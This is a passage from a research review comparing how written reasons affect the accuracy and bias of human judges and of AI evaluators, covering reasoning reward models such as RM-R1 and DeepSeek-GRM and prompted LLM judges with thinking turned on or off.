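| Framing as losses | 28.3 points | −4.4 (t = −1.05) | −9.5 (t = −2.26) |
| Ignoring scale | 0.2 points | +10.1 (t = 1.92) | +5.3 (t = 1.00) |

The signs in the last row are reversed because this bias is a failure to respond to a difference. A scheme that creates five times as many jobs should attract more support, but support rose by only 0.2 points. Written reasons increased the response to scale by 10.1 points, which was just short of statistical significance. Chen and Libgober point out that there is no natural benchmark for how large the response should be.

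Although the party result is null, it makes a reduction of more than about six points from written reasons unlikely. The t-value for the cost-benefit calculation implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the estimate for written reasons should be about as precise because it comes from the same people.

The framing result is less encouraging than it looks in the table, because each change there is an average over people who did and did not also follow the other procedure. When Chen and Libgober separated the four groups, the framing effect was 26.8 points with neither procedure and 12.9 points with both. It was 3.7 points larger among people who only wrote reasons than among people who did neither, a difference small enough to be chance. The average reduction of 4.4 points from writing reasons therefore came from people who had also done the arithmetic. An AI evaluator that writes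 only a free-form critique resembles the group that only wrote reasons.

Chen and Libgober offer an explanation for the difference between the party label and the other biases. Framing and insensitivity to scale seem to come from quick emotional reactions, which slower thought can correct. Party loyalty affects slow thought too, since people look harder for arguments that support a conclusion they want to reach. A loyal partisan asked for a few sentences can always write something vague but plausible, whereas having to do a calculation makes them consider what the bill would achieve and cost.

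Oddly, the calculation reduced the party effect about as much among people whose answers made no arithmetical sense as among those whose answers did. On scale, only people with plausible calculations seem to have improved. These comparisons are tentative because they rest on smaller groups, but they suggest that, for at least some biases, the questions people have to answer may matter more than whether they answer them correctly.

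None of the participants was an official, and their answers had no consequences. Chen and Libgober cite a review of paired experiments in which the size of an effect differed between elites and ordinary people in only 12 percent of cases, which is some evidence that officials have the same biases. It is still unclear whether a few sentences typed into a survey resemble the reasons an agency prepares for a hostile court.

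### When reasons have no effect or do harm

The absence of a court may be important. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock described when having to justify a decision helps. As Chen and Libgober summarize it, people who expect to answer to an unknown audience pay more attention to how they decide. The extra attention reduces a bias only if it brings to mind a better way of solving the problem. Accountability can also make a bias worse if the biased option is easier to justify.

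In a 2014 experiment that Chen and Libgober mention, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook urged people to judge an energy law even-handedly and told them that they would have to justify their view. Party cues then had substantially less influence. Chen and Libgober's participants wrote their reasons without being urged to be even-handed, and the effect of the party label did not change. Because the earlier experiment combined the appeal to fairness with the demand for a justification, it is hard to tell which of the two reduced the influence of party cues.

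Liu also tested the effect of an audience on judges. They had to decide whether an insurer must pay out for a man who drowned after jumping into a swollen river to save a child. Liu told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their anonymized decisions and reasoning. Full payment was ordered by 16 of the 25 judges who were told this and 18 of the 29 who were not. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Anonymous publicity is also a poor substitute for what Wald had in mind, a judge's reputation with colleagues who know her name.

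A 1991 study by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler also fits Lerner and Tetlock's warning about options that are easy to justify. Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyse first why they liked or disliked each one. These students' ratings agreed less with those of trained tasters than the other students' ratings did, so by that standard, listing reasons made the judgments worse. The usual explanation is that people wrote down whatever features came easily to mind and then adjusted their preferences to match.

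Later work partly supports the finding. Liu cites a 2000 study in which John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons also harmed decisions on an aesthetic task. He adds that intuition does not always lead to better decisions in such areas, and cites experiments by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates in which people who wrote out their thinking were less prone to framing effects. Liu concludes that the problem hardly concerns judges, because legal decisions are analytical. This seems too quick, since judges also assess whether a witness is credible and how much punishment a crime deserves, and these are the rulings that Oldfather expected written reasons to distort. AI evaluators score poems and advertisements as well as proofs, so the jam study is relevant to a large part of what they do.

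### Less bias does not always mean more right answers

Apart from the jam tasting, hardly any of these experiments had a trusted answer to compare decisions with. Liu's bribery case shows why this matters. Among judges who decided directly, about 63 percent convicted, counting both versions of the case together. Among those who wrote reasons, the figure was about 59 percent, and the bribe no longer made much difference. If the woman acted in lawful self-defence, writing reduced the share of wrong verdicts from 63 to 59 percent. If she went too far, the same change increased it from 37 to 41 percent. The bias shrinks either way. (The four-point shift is well within chance in a group this small, so it serves only as an illustration.)

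The reverse can also happen. A procedure might make judges twice as good at reading the law of self-defence without changing the bribe's influence, and an experiment on bias would then show no benefit.

Liu writes that his judges were more likely to decide correctly when they were less confident. He has no measure of correctness to support this in the bribery case. His claim is stronger in the motorcycle case, where he takes the law to require full compensation, and judges who wrote their reasons first were twice as likely to order it. But he calls even this a close case, and a lawyer who thinks courts may reduce an award that would ruin a poor family would count the same result as a loss of accuracy.

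In four pre-registered experiments on cases like that one, Katz and Zamir (2025, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*) tested whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal rule when it would produce an unfair result. They also tested whether an earlier ruling that bent the rule in a hard case affects the decision in a later, easy case, where the rule and fairness agree, and whether reason-giving changes that effect. This comes close to Schauer's idea that a reason commits the court that gives it. But following the rule more often is an improvement only for those who think the rule should take priority over fairness.

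Sometimes judges show no bias for written reasons to reduce. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges realistic materials on a car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the outcome. Most other experiments use short online cases, which may exaggerate both the bias and the benefit of anything that makes judges slow down. In Liu's experiment, for example, participants who decided directly took less than four minutes on average.

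Researchers have measured how some other features of courts affect accuracy. Engel describes an experiment in which the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate, and another in which panels made fewer errors than single judges. Counting the panel members' votes was enough to produce the gain, without any discussion. Designers of AI evaluators use the same principle when they sample many critiques and average the scores, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging rather than the critiques.

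Only one of these lines of research has so far tested people and language models on the same cases. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, in contrast to its effect on people. The models were also much more rigid. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored fairness, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Written reasons can change very little when a model already gives nearly the same verdict every time, so the result may not hold for comparisons in which a model's verdict could go either way.

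## Reward models trained to write a critique before scoring

The language models in Katz and Zamir's experiments gave reasons only because a prompt told them to. Developers of generative reward models also train the model until its critiques tend to end in the right verdict. If writing reasons can make an evaluator more accurate, the effect should be easiest to find in these models.

### Two designs from 2024

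Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training Google's open Gemma models to check solutions to maths problems. One verifier gave only a number, another answered "Yes" or "No" directly, and a third wrote a critique before answering "Yes" or "No". The direct verifier did about as well as the number-only one, or slightly better, so most of the improvement came with the critique.

The headline results make that improvement look larger than it was because they compare the critique-writing verifier with no verifier. After training only on grade-school problems, the critique-writing verifier was used to pick the best of several solutions to harder ones. In abstract algebra, the solver answered 37.9 percent of questions correctly with no verifier, 50 percent with the number-only verifier and 53.5 percent with the critique-writing verifier, so the critique added 3.5 percentage points. It added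 3.1 points in college mathematics and half a point in elementary mathematics.

Critique-out-Loud, the model that Ankner and colleagues published in the same month, was trained on critiques by a much more capable model. Zhang and colleagues objected that Ankner's team had not filtered those critiques for correctness. Checking only the verdicts of their own training critiques would have let bad ones through, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They therefore gave the model that wrote the critiques a correct solution to each problem, and verifiers trained on its critiques did significantly better.

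### The training recipe

Most developers now begin with supervised training on critiques. For *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain why the preferred answer in each pair was better. They then trained Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to reproduce about 8,700 of these explanations. The stronger models received the verdict before writing, so their explanations resemble the judicial opinions that the legal realists described, which work backwards from a result.

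Another method is to let a model judge without knowing the answer and keep only critiques with the right verdict. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*CompassJudger-2*, 2025) did this with critiques from a larger Qwen model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025) used a similar filter for DeepSeek's reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, and also dropped questions that the model always judged correctly. When the model rarely reached the right verdict on a question, they told it which answer was best and asked again. With this hint, the model sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

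In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques and receives a reward r for each. In RM-R1, r is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several critiques of the same answers and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose six of eight critiques end in the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each of the six gets an A of about 0.58 and each of the other two about −1.73. The optimizer then makes the six more likely and the two less likely. If all eight end in the right verdict, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Because this kind of reward depends only on the verdict, Wang and colleagues also reward reasons that match those of human experts, and Li and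 colleagues train on critiques that people wrote.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, added a reward that the model earns only if it picks the right answer whichever order the two appear in, to discourage it from favouring the first. They also used paired data to train a version that scores each answer separately and earns a reward if the better one gets the higher score. *IRPM* (2026) extends this by comparing each sampled score for one answer with a group of sampled scores for the other.

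The last step is to combine the verdicts of many critiques of the same answer when the model is in use. Zhang and colleagues usually average over 32 critiques. DeepSeek-GRM gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and adds them up, so answers that often tie on one critique can differ by a few points over 32. Its developers also trained a second, scalar model to judge the critiques and guide the vote.

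Taking a majority vote over several critiques corrects only mistakes that vary from one critique to the next. If a model judges a question correctly 60 percent of the time, a majority of five independent critiques will be right about 68 percent of the time. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right only about 32 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the model was already right more often than wrong on most of the questions where its verdict varies.

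### The same data with and without a critique

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) provides the best-controlled test of the critique's effect. It started with versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason step by step, and used reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs of answers. It also trained a control, DirectJudge, from the same base models and data, to give its verdict without reasoning. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

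| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B, reasons first | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B, direct | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 32B, reasons first | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Scores on RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers maths and code, rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model (7B, or 7 billion parameters) and 7.4 points for the larger one (32B). Scores in the other categories rose or fell by a few points with no clear pattern. The larger model lost four points on hard chat, but that is only about 18 of 456 pairs and may be partly chance. On PandaLM, a test set of human preferences, agreement rose by two to three points.

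The comparison with the DirectJudge control probably overstates the value of the critique, because the base models had been trained to reason at length before answering and DirectJudge answered without doing so. A base model without that training would lose less accuracy by answering directly.

Chen, Li and colleagues ran their control on an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B. It averaged 77.4 percent over three benchmarks when trained on final verdicts alone, and 81.2 percent with the full recipe, which included critiques and reinforcement learning. Most of the gain was on RMB, a benchmark that mainly covers everyday requests and harmful ones, where accuracy rose from 65.9 to 73.0 percent. The gains were 3.7 points on RM-Bench and half a point on RewardBench.

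This comparison changes both the training algorithm and whether the model writes a critique. A smaller comparison uses supervised training for both models, on the same set of about 9,000 examples. The critique-writing model scored 2.6 points higher on average, with most of the gain again on RMB. It still had more to learn from, because its examples included explanations by o3 or Claude, while the other model saw only which answer won.

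Another version of the model in the same experiment helps separate the effect of learning from critiques from the effect of writing them. The researchers taught this version to write critiques, then trained it to give verdicts without writing a critique first. It averaged 77.8 percent, barely better than the 77.4 percent for the model that had never seen a critique. Learning from critiques was of little use unless the model went on to write its own, although the later training may also have erased some of what it had learned.

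The results for DeepSeek-GRM are less favourable to critiques. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a scalar model from the same base, Gemma-2-27B. On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers, the scalar model scored 67.5 percent and DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the scalar model scored higher in all six parts of the benchmark. On competition maths it scored 73.2 percent to DeepSeek-GRM's 68.8, and on short computer programs, where guessing scores 50, it scored 68.8 to 50.1. DeepSeek-GRM scored lower even though it was trained on over a million more judging examples.

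The order reverses on the other two benchmarks used to test both models, with the generative model ahead by 4.3 points on RewardBench and 11.1 on RMB. Liu, Wang and colleagues also rebuilt Critique-out-Loud on the same base model. Over the four tests (counting PPE's two halves separately), it averaged 68.7 percent, against 68.6 for the scalar model. It scored 5.5 points higher than the scalar model on RMB but 4.3 lower on PPE's checkable questions. Averages can hide such differences, and a developer who reported only one of these benchmarks could conclude either that writing critiques improves accuracy or that it reduces it.

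*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. The 7B model's agreement with human labels on PandaLM was 78.3 percent after reinforcement learning with written reasoning and 73.6 percent after supervised training on the same data. This comparison is mainly between training methods, so it shows that how a model learns to judge matters but does not isolate the effect of the written critique.

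### A test on songs

Experts rate works of art on a scale, which allows a different kind of check. *MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained an audio model on 2,199 songs that experts had rated for coherence, memorability, vocal naturalness, structure and musicality. The model writes a critique of a song under these five headings and then gives five scores. The control has the same early training but scores the song without writing a critique.

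Without the critique, the average squared error on 200 other songs rose from 0.23 to 0.50. The ranking of the songs hardly changed, and the average rank correlation with the experts was 0.88 in both cases. The model that scored without a critique gave scores in a narrow, high range.

A developer could correct most of that without a critique. If a model's scores have a correlation ρ with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores have variance σ², the best linear rescaling leaves an average squared error of σ²(1 − ρ²). Average ρ was 0.907 with critiques and 0.905 without, so after rescaling the errors should differ by only about 2 percent. An older type of scoring model, trained on the same songs but writing no critiques, had an error of 0.29, close to MuseCritic's. The critique seems to have improved the model's use of the scale more than its ability to distinguish better songs from worse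 ones.

### What a leaderboard gap contains

The gains look far larger on leaderboards. In Chen, Li and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, a well-known 27B scalar model, scores 67.3 percent on RM-Bench, while the best RM-R1 model scores 83.9 percent. We can use their other results to break down this 16.6-point gap.

| Model | RM-Bench | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar model, from Gemma-2-27B | 67.3% | |
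| Qwen2.5-32B trained on verdicts alone | 75.4% | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with the full RM-R1 recipe | 79.1% | +3.7 |
| RM-R1 from a Qwen model already trained to reason | 83.9% | +4.8 |

About half of the gap exists without any written critique and comes from a different base model and different training data, which for RM-R1 included extra pairs in maths and code. Adding critiques and reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 points. The last 4.8 points come from a base model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. This gain also depends partly on writing, because the model has to write out its reasoning to use what it learned.

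The same model's reported score also varies between papers. RM-R1's 32B chat-based model scores 91.4 percent on RewardBench in its developers' table and 92.9 percent in the table that Zhang, Cao and colleagues compiled. This 1.5-point difference is larger than the 0.8-point gain from reasoning in the 32B comparison with DirectJudge. Developers often copy other models' published scores instead of rerunning the models. *Think Twice* (2025), which introduces a reward model that judges in two passes, states that it gives priority to published results.

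Large gains over a model without this training also don't show how much the critique helped. CompassJudger-2's 7B model scored 63.1 percent on JudgeBench, while the chat model it was built from scored 23.2 percent. But CompassJudger-2 was trained on a large and varied set of data, any part of which may have contributed to the gain.

Whitehouse and colleagues' main results have the same limitation. J1's 70B model scored 69.6 percent on PPE, against 65.8 for the Llama model it started from and 67.5 for DeepSeek's much smaller scalar model. The most informative comparison is with EvalPlanner, which also writes its reasoning and learned from the same 22,000 artificial pairs through an older training method. J1 scored 1.7 points higher than EvalPlanner. Because both models write, that 1.7-point part of J1's lead comes from how it was trained.

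### Content, computation, solving and voting

Writing a critique gives the model both information to use in its verdict and more time to compute. Longer reasoning tends to improve accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 14B model with length limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy rose with the limit. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports the same trend at three model sizes. But a higher limit allows both more computation and more useful content, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributes.

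Chen, Hu and colleagues gave a model a small extra reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, but its judgments did not improve. Agreement with human labels stayed at 78.3 percent, and the F1 score, which also reflects how well a model handles the less common verdicts, fell from 75.1 to 71.3. Longer critiques seem to help only when the model needs the space.

The content of the critique matters in some models. When Zhuang and colleagues gave MuseCritic critiques of other songs, its errors grew and its rankings got worse on all five aspects. These critiques were about as long as the right ones, so the model must have been using their content. The test doesn't show how the model would do with neutral filler text, because a critique of the wrong song can mislead it.

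A reward model trained on poor critiques can score less accurately than one that writes none. MuseCritic's developers trained one version on critiques that the audio model wrote before it had learned to write them properly. That version's average rank correlation with the experts was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the model that wrote no critiques. Training on Gemini's critiques gave 0.76, even though music experts had checked them. The developers suspect that the model learned to score from critiques in Gemini's style and then had to score from its own, which were written in a different style.

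*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) compares how critiques from several other models affect scalar reward models, which read the critiques but don't write any. A reward model built on LLaMA-7B got 54.5 percent of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right without critiques, 43.1 percent with critiques from a weak chat model, and 75.0 percent with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. It was a poor reward model to begin with, scoring only 20 percent on ordinary chat without critiques, much worse than guessing. A larger model, with 35 billion parameters, gained two points even from the weak critiques, perhaps because it was better at ignoring their mistakes.

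Useful content can be principles to judge by rather than better arguments. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried giving models a list of such principles. Principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself slightly lowered its score on RewardBench's hard chat questions, from 76.1 to 75.9 percent. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, GPT-4o reached 77.8 percent, and Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1 to 68.0. But they needed the correct labels to choose those principles, and a principle such as "prefer the shorter reply" can give away the answer when it is picked for a particular pair.

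In maths, the most useful part of a critique may be the evaluator's own solution. RM-R1 first sorts questions into reasoning and chat. For reasoning questions, it solves the problem and compares the two answers with its solution, while for chat it writes a weighted list of criteria. When Chen, Li and colleagues added the sorting step, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 94.2 to 96.3 percent, while accuracy on its hard chat questions barely changed. J1 also learned to write reference answers for comparison.

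Training evaluators to solve problems also helps them judge answers. Zhang and colleagues found that verifiers improved when their training included correct solutions to imitate, though too many made them worse. *Libra* (2025) describes a similar test with Qwen2.5-32B, in which adding ordinary reasoning problems to the training data raised accuracy on a reasoning benchmark from 76.2 to 77.1 percent. *Libra* infers that judging and answering are closely connected. An evaluator that can solve a problem can pick the answer that matches its own without understanding where the other one went wrong.

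This may explain why DeepSeek-GRM did so badly on code. Gemma-2-27B had no special training in long reasoning, and a critique of a program is of little use if the model writing it cannot work out what the program does. Voting over 32 critiques, guided by the second model, raised accuracy on programs only from 50.1 to 50.8 percent, as one would expect if most of its errors recurred from one critique to the next. The same procedure raised accuracy on following instructions by more than ten points.

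Voting usually adds less than that. Sixteen votes took the 7B model in *Reward Reasoning Model* from 82.2 to 84.8 percent on RewardBench, and the 32B model from 91.2 to 91.9. The 32B model's gain of 0.7 points was close to the 0.8 points that reasoning had added, but it required sixteen critiques instead of one. With 32 votes, J1 gained 1.5 points on PPE at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger. A fair comparison would give scalar models a similar compute budget, for example by averaging several of them.

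### Whether the gains are limited to maths and code

Several results suggest that the gains come mostly on questions that require reasoning. The DirectJudge comparison is the clearest evidence. Chen, Hu and colleagues also found that JudgeLRM's gain was larger in PandaLM subject areas where more of the questions require reasoning. The trend fits closely, but it is based on only five subject areas, which is weak support. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested evaluators on text and images, also found that thinking helped more with verifiable reasoning than with open-ended tasks.

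Whitehouse and colleagues' results for untrained evaluators support the same conclusion. They compared a 70B Llama model with a version that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The reasoning version scored 80.8 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 69.5 percent for the original, but it agreed with human preferences on PPE only slightly more often (66.1 percent compared with 65.9). Disagreement between people may limit how high any evaluator can score on PPE.

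The gains on RMB don't fit this pattern, because RMB is mostly not about maths or code. Critique-writing models beat their controls there by 7.1 points in RM-R1, 11.1 in DeepSeek-GRM and 5.5 in the rebuilt Critique-out-Loud. The training examples were also unlike RMB's questions, which suggests that writing critiques may have a second benefit, helping models judge unfamiliar kinds of questions. A model trained only on verdicts may learn shortcuts that work on its training data but fail elsewhere. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most preferred answers in the data are detailed or polite, a scalar model can learn to reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

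RM-R1's results offer some support. Training its verdict-only model on the full data instead of about 9,000 examples raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it by a point on RMB. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) reported a more extreme case. A scalar model did worse than guessing on reasoning questions from a source it had not trained on, while a model trained to reason before its verdict did much better. Writing a critique may help on unfamiliar questions because the model has to apply a criterion to the answers it is judging. Nobody has tested this directly by matching a scalar and a generative model on familiar questions and then comparing them on unfamiliar ones.

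In an example from Chen, Li and colleagues, RM-R1 compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gave accuracy the most weight among its criteria and chose the right list. A version without the supervised stage preferred the other list because it was comprehensive and well organised. But RM-R1 rejected that list partly for including vision loss, which is a known complication of the disease. Training had rewarded the model for its verdicts, and its medical reasoning here was only partly correct.

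### Using the critic to train another model

Accuracy on a benchmark is useful to developers mainly if it leads to better models. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that a 7B model improved steadily at science and general knowledge questions when it was trained on rewards from the 32B evaluator, without access to correct answers. The evaluator can only compare two answers at a time, so each of the eight answers to a question was compared with four others, and an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, converted the wins and losses into rewards. This takes 32 written comparisons per question.

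In a second experiment, GPT-4o and two reasoning reward models each chose the better answers for training Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with GPT-4o's choices and to 55.4 with the 32B reward model's, though the margins of error overlap. Both experiments show that evaluators that write critiques can be used to train other models successfully. But neither used DirectJudge to supply rewards, so an evaluator that writes no critique might have done as well.

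Zhuang and colleagues did include that control by training a small song generator with rewards from MuseCritic and, separately, from the version that scores directly. Direct scoring improved eight of nine measures of song quality, and MuseCritic did better on all nine. The differences were small. On the five measures scored from 1 to 5, direct scoring raised results by 0.03 to 0.05 and MuseCritic by 0.05 to 0.06. Five of the nine measures also come from the project that supplied MuseCritic's training data, so the generator may partly have learned the tastes of that project's raters.

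The developers think the critique helped by spreading out scores that direct scoring had compressed into a narrow range. But standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which cancels any uniform compression. If the small advantage is real, it more likely comes from differences in how the two versions rank songs by the same generator. The test on 200 songs from many systems was not designed to measure those differences.

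A reward model can sometimes work without written reasons. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a generative verifier without written rationales and uses its confidence as the reward for another model. The verifier has a reference answer to compare with, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself, as it otherwise might in a critique.

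## Switching written reasons on and off in prompted LLM judges

With a prompted LLM judge, a researcher can keep the model and the answers fixed and change only the demand for reasons.

Researchers switch an LLM judge's written reasons on and off in two ways. Some edit the prompt to ask for either a short explanation followed by a score or the score alone. Others use the thinking mode built into many recent models, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it replies. Some models also let the user choose how much effort to spend on this reasoning. It is separate from the reply and readers often never see it, so a judge can reason for several pages and then give a one-letter verdict.

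### Gains from thinking mode

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on RewardBench. Each model compared every pair of answers in both orders, with thinking off and with thinking on, using the same prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, with thinking off and then on.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
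|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

All twelve accuracy figures rose. Jayarao and colleagues say the gap was largest on hard chat, but in their figures accuracy rose more on reasoning at every model size. The smallest model scored below 50 percent on hard chat and safety in both modes, which is worse than guessing.

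The 4B model's result on reasoning tasks also bears on the lawyers' claim that some decisions "won't write". With thinking on, the model got only 3.9 percent of these verdicts wrong, so thinking can have overturned at most 3.9 percent that were right before. Since accuracy rose by 19 points, thinking must have corrected nearly six wrong verdicts for every right one it overturned, and possibly many more. On hard chat, the same calculation gives a minimum ratio of only about two to one.

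Other methods improved the 4B model's accuracy less than thinking did. Combining three direct verdicts took three times the computation of one, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for thinking, and never added more than 1.6 points. A reference answer from the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy on reasoning from 77.1 to 85.7 percent, a little under half the gain from thinking.

Safety was the exception. A rubric that spelled out what counts as a proper refusal took the 4B model from 84.2 to 95.3 percent, well above the 87.7 percent it reached by thinking. The model seems to have needed the policy more than it needed time. (The same rubric made the 0.6B model slightly worse.)

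Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8B parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, while verdicts on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. After reading individual cases, they concluded that reasoning helps when an evaluator has to check intermediate steps, changes nothing when the better answer is obvious, and makes verdicts worse when the model widens the question and weighs things that don't matter. Larger models had less to gain because their direct verdicts were already better. They propose a router, a small program that predicts for each comparison whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

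Writing reasons can slow a judge more than a count of computations suggests, because a model reads its prompt all at once but writes one token at a time. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4B model from the newer Qwen3.5 family took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop with thinking on. A model of the same size that outputs only a decision took 0.7 seconds. Thinking did improve accuracy. With it, the small model scored 84.0 percent on JudgeBench, about level with the much larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With thinking off, it had changed 43.1 percent of its JudgeBench verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The test with thinking used only one order, though, so 84.0 percent is not comparable with scores under JudgeBench's stricter two-order rule.

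### Consistency is a different measure

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took the other route and removed the explanation from the reply. They gave 13 models 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version the six answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard version one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them all. Each LLM judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders, and could call a tie. Let y_ij be 1 if it prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. Instability is then the share of pairs on which the verdict fails to reverse when the order does:

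instability = (1/15) Σ 𝟙[y_ij ≠ −y_ji]

A second measure counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change before all of them fitted a single ranking.

On the easy pairs, ten of the 13 models became less stable without an explanation. Instability rose from 0.221 to 0.364 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.072 to 0.082 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 0.157 to 0.129 for DeepSeek-V3. On the hard pairs, seven models got worse and six got better. Feng and colleagues say that removing the explanation harms weaker models most. That fits Llama but not GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the least stable models on the hard pairs and whose instability fell from 0.502 to 0.417.

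Neither measure assesses accuracy. An evaluator that always preferred the longer answer would have an instability of zero, and so would one that called every pair a tie. The second measure gives a minimum number of errors, because verdicts that contradict one another cannot all be right, but a fully consistent ranking can still put the worst answers first. Across the 13 models, both measures correlated closely with error rates on RewardBench 2 (rank correlations of about 0.88), which makes them useful for choosing between models. But this does not show that an explanation that makes a model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

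The hard maths questions suggest that a judge can be more consistent without being more accurate. Nine of the 13 models were more consistent on these questions when they gave no explanation, although other researchers find that reasoning improves accuracy most clearly in maths. One possible reason is that six solutions by the same model often reach the same result, and an LLM judge that does not look closely will call them equal every time.

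When Feng and colleagues also had models write their criteria once per question and apply the same list to every pair of answers, instability fell by 16.1 percent. These written reasons carried over from one comparison to the next, which is close to what Schauer expects of a court's reasons. Adding more argument had less predictable effects. When several copies of Qwen3-4B debated the hard pairs in roles such as critic and psychologist, instability rose from 0.386 to 0.651, but the same procedure made a larger Qwen model somewhat steadier.

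### How an explanation can make scores worse

The clearest evidence that written reasons can reduce accuracy depends on how the developer reads the score. An LLM judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score, and most software reports the most likely one. Developers can instead use the mean, which weights every score by its probability.

Suppose that a model, writing no explanation, gives two answers these probabilities:

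| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.7 |

A and B have the same most likely score, but the probabilities plainly favor A, so its mean is higher. Now suppose the model must write an explanation before scoring. It writes that A is clear but omits a minor point, and the probability of a score of 7 is then 0.98. It writes something equally moderate about B, with the same result. Both means are now close to 7, and the preference for A has almost disappeared. The probabilities now depend on the one explanation the model wrote for each answer and no longer reflect the others it might have written.

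Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale when it scored directly and 0.3 when it wrote a brief explanation first. Explanations narrowed the distribution in every setting they measured. The next table gives the effect on accuracy, in percent, when the models scored RewardBench answers one at a time.

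| LLM judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, direct | Mean, with explanation | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation added an average of 6.5 points when developers used the mean score, but only 1.4 when they used the most likely score. Wang and colleagues also tested a format in which the model scores both answers in one prompt. Across the two scoring formats, direct scoring beat written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases with the mean. With the most likely score, it won 26 and tied two. Narrowing therefore accounts for most of the loss, but perhaps not all of it.

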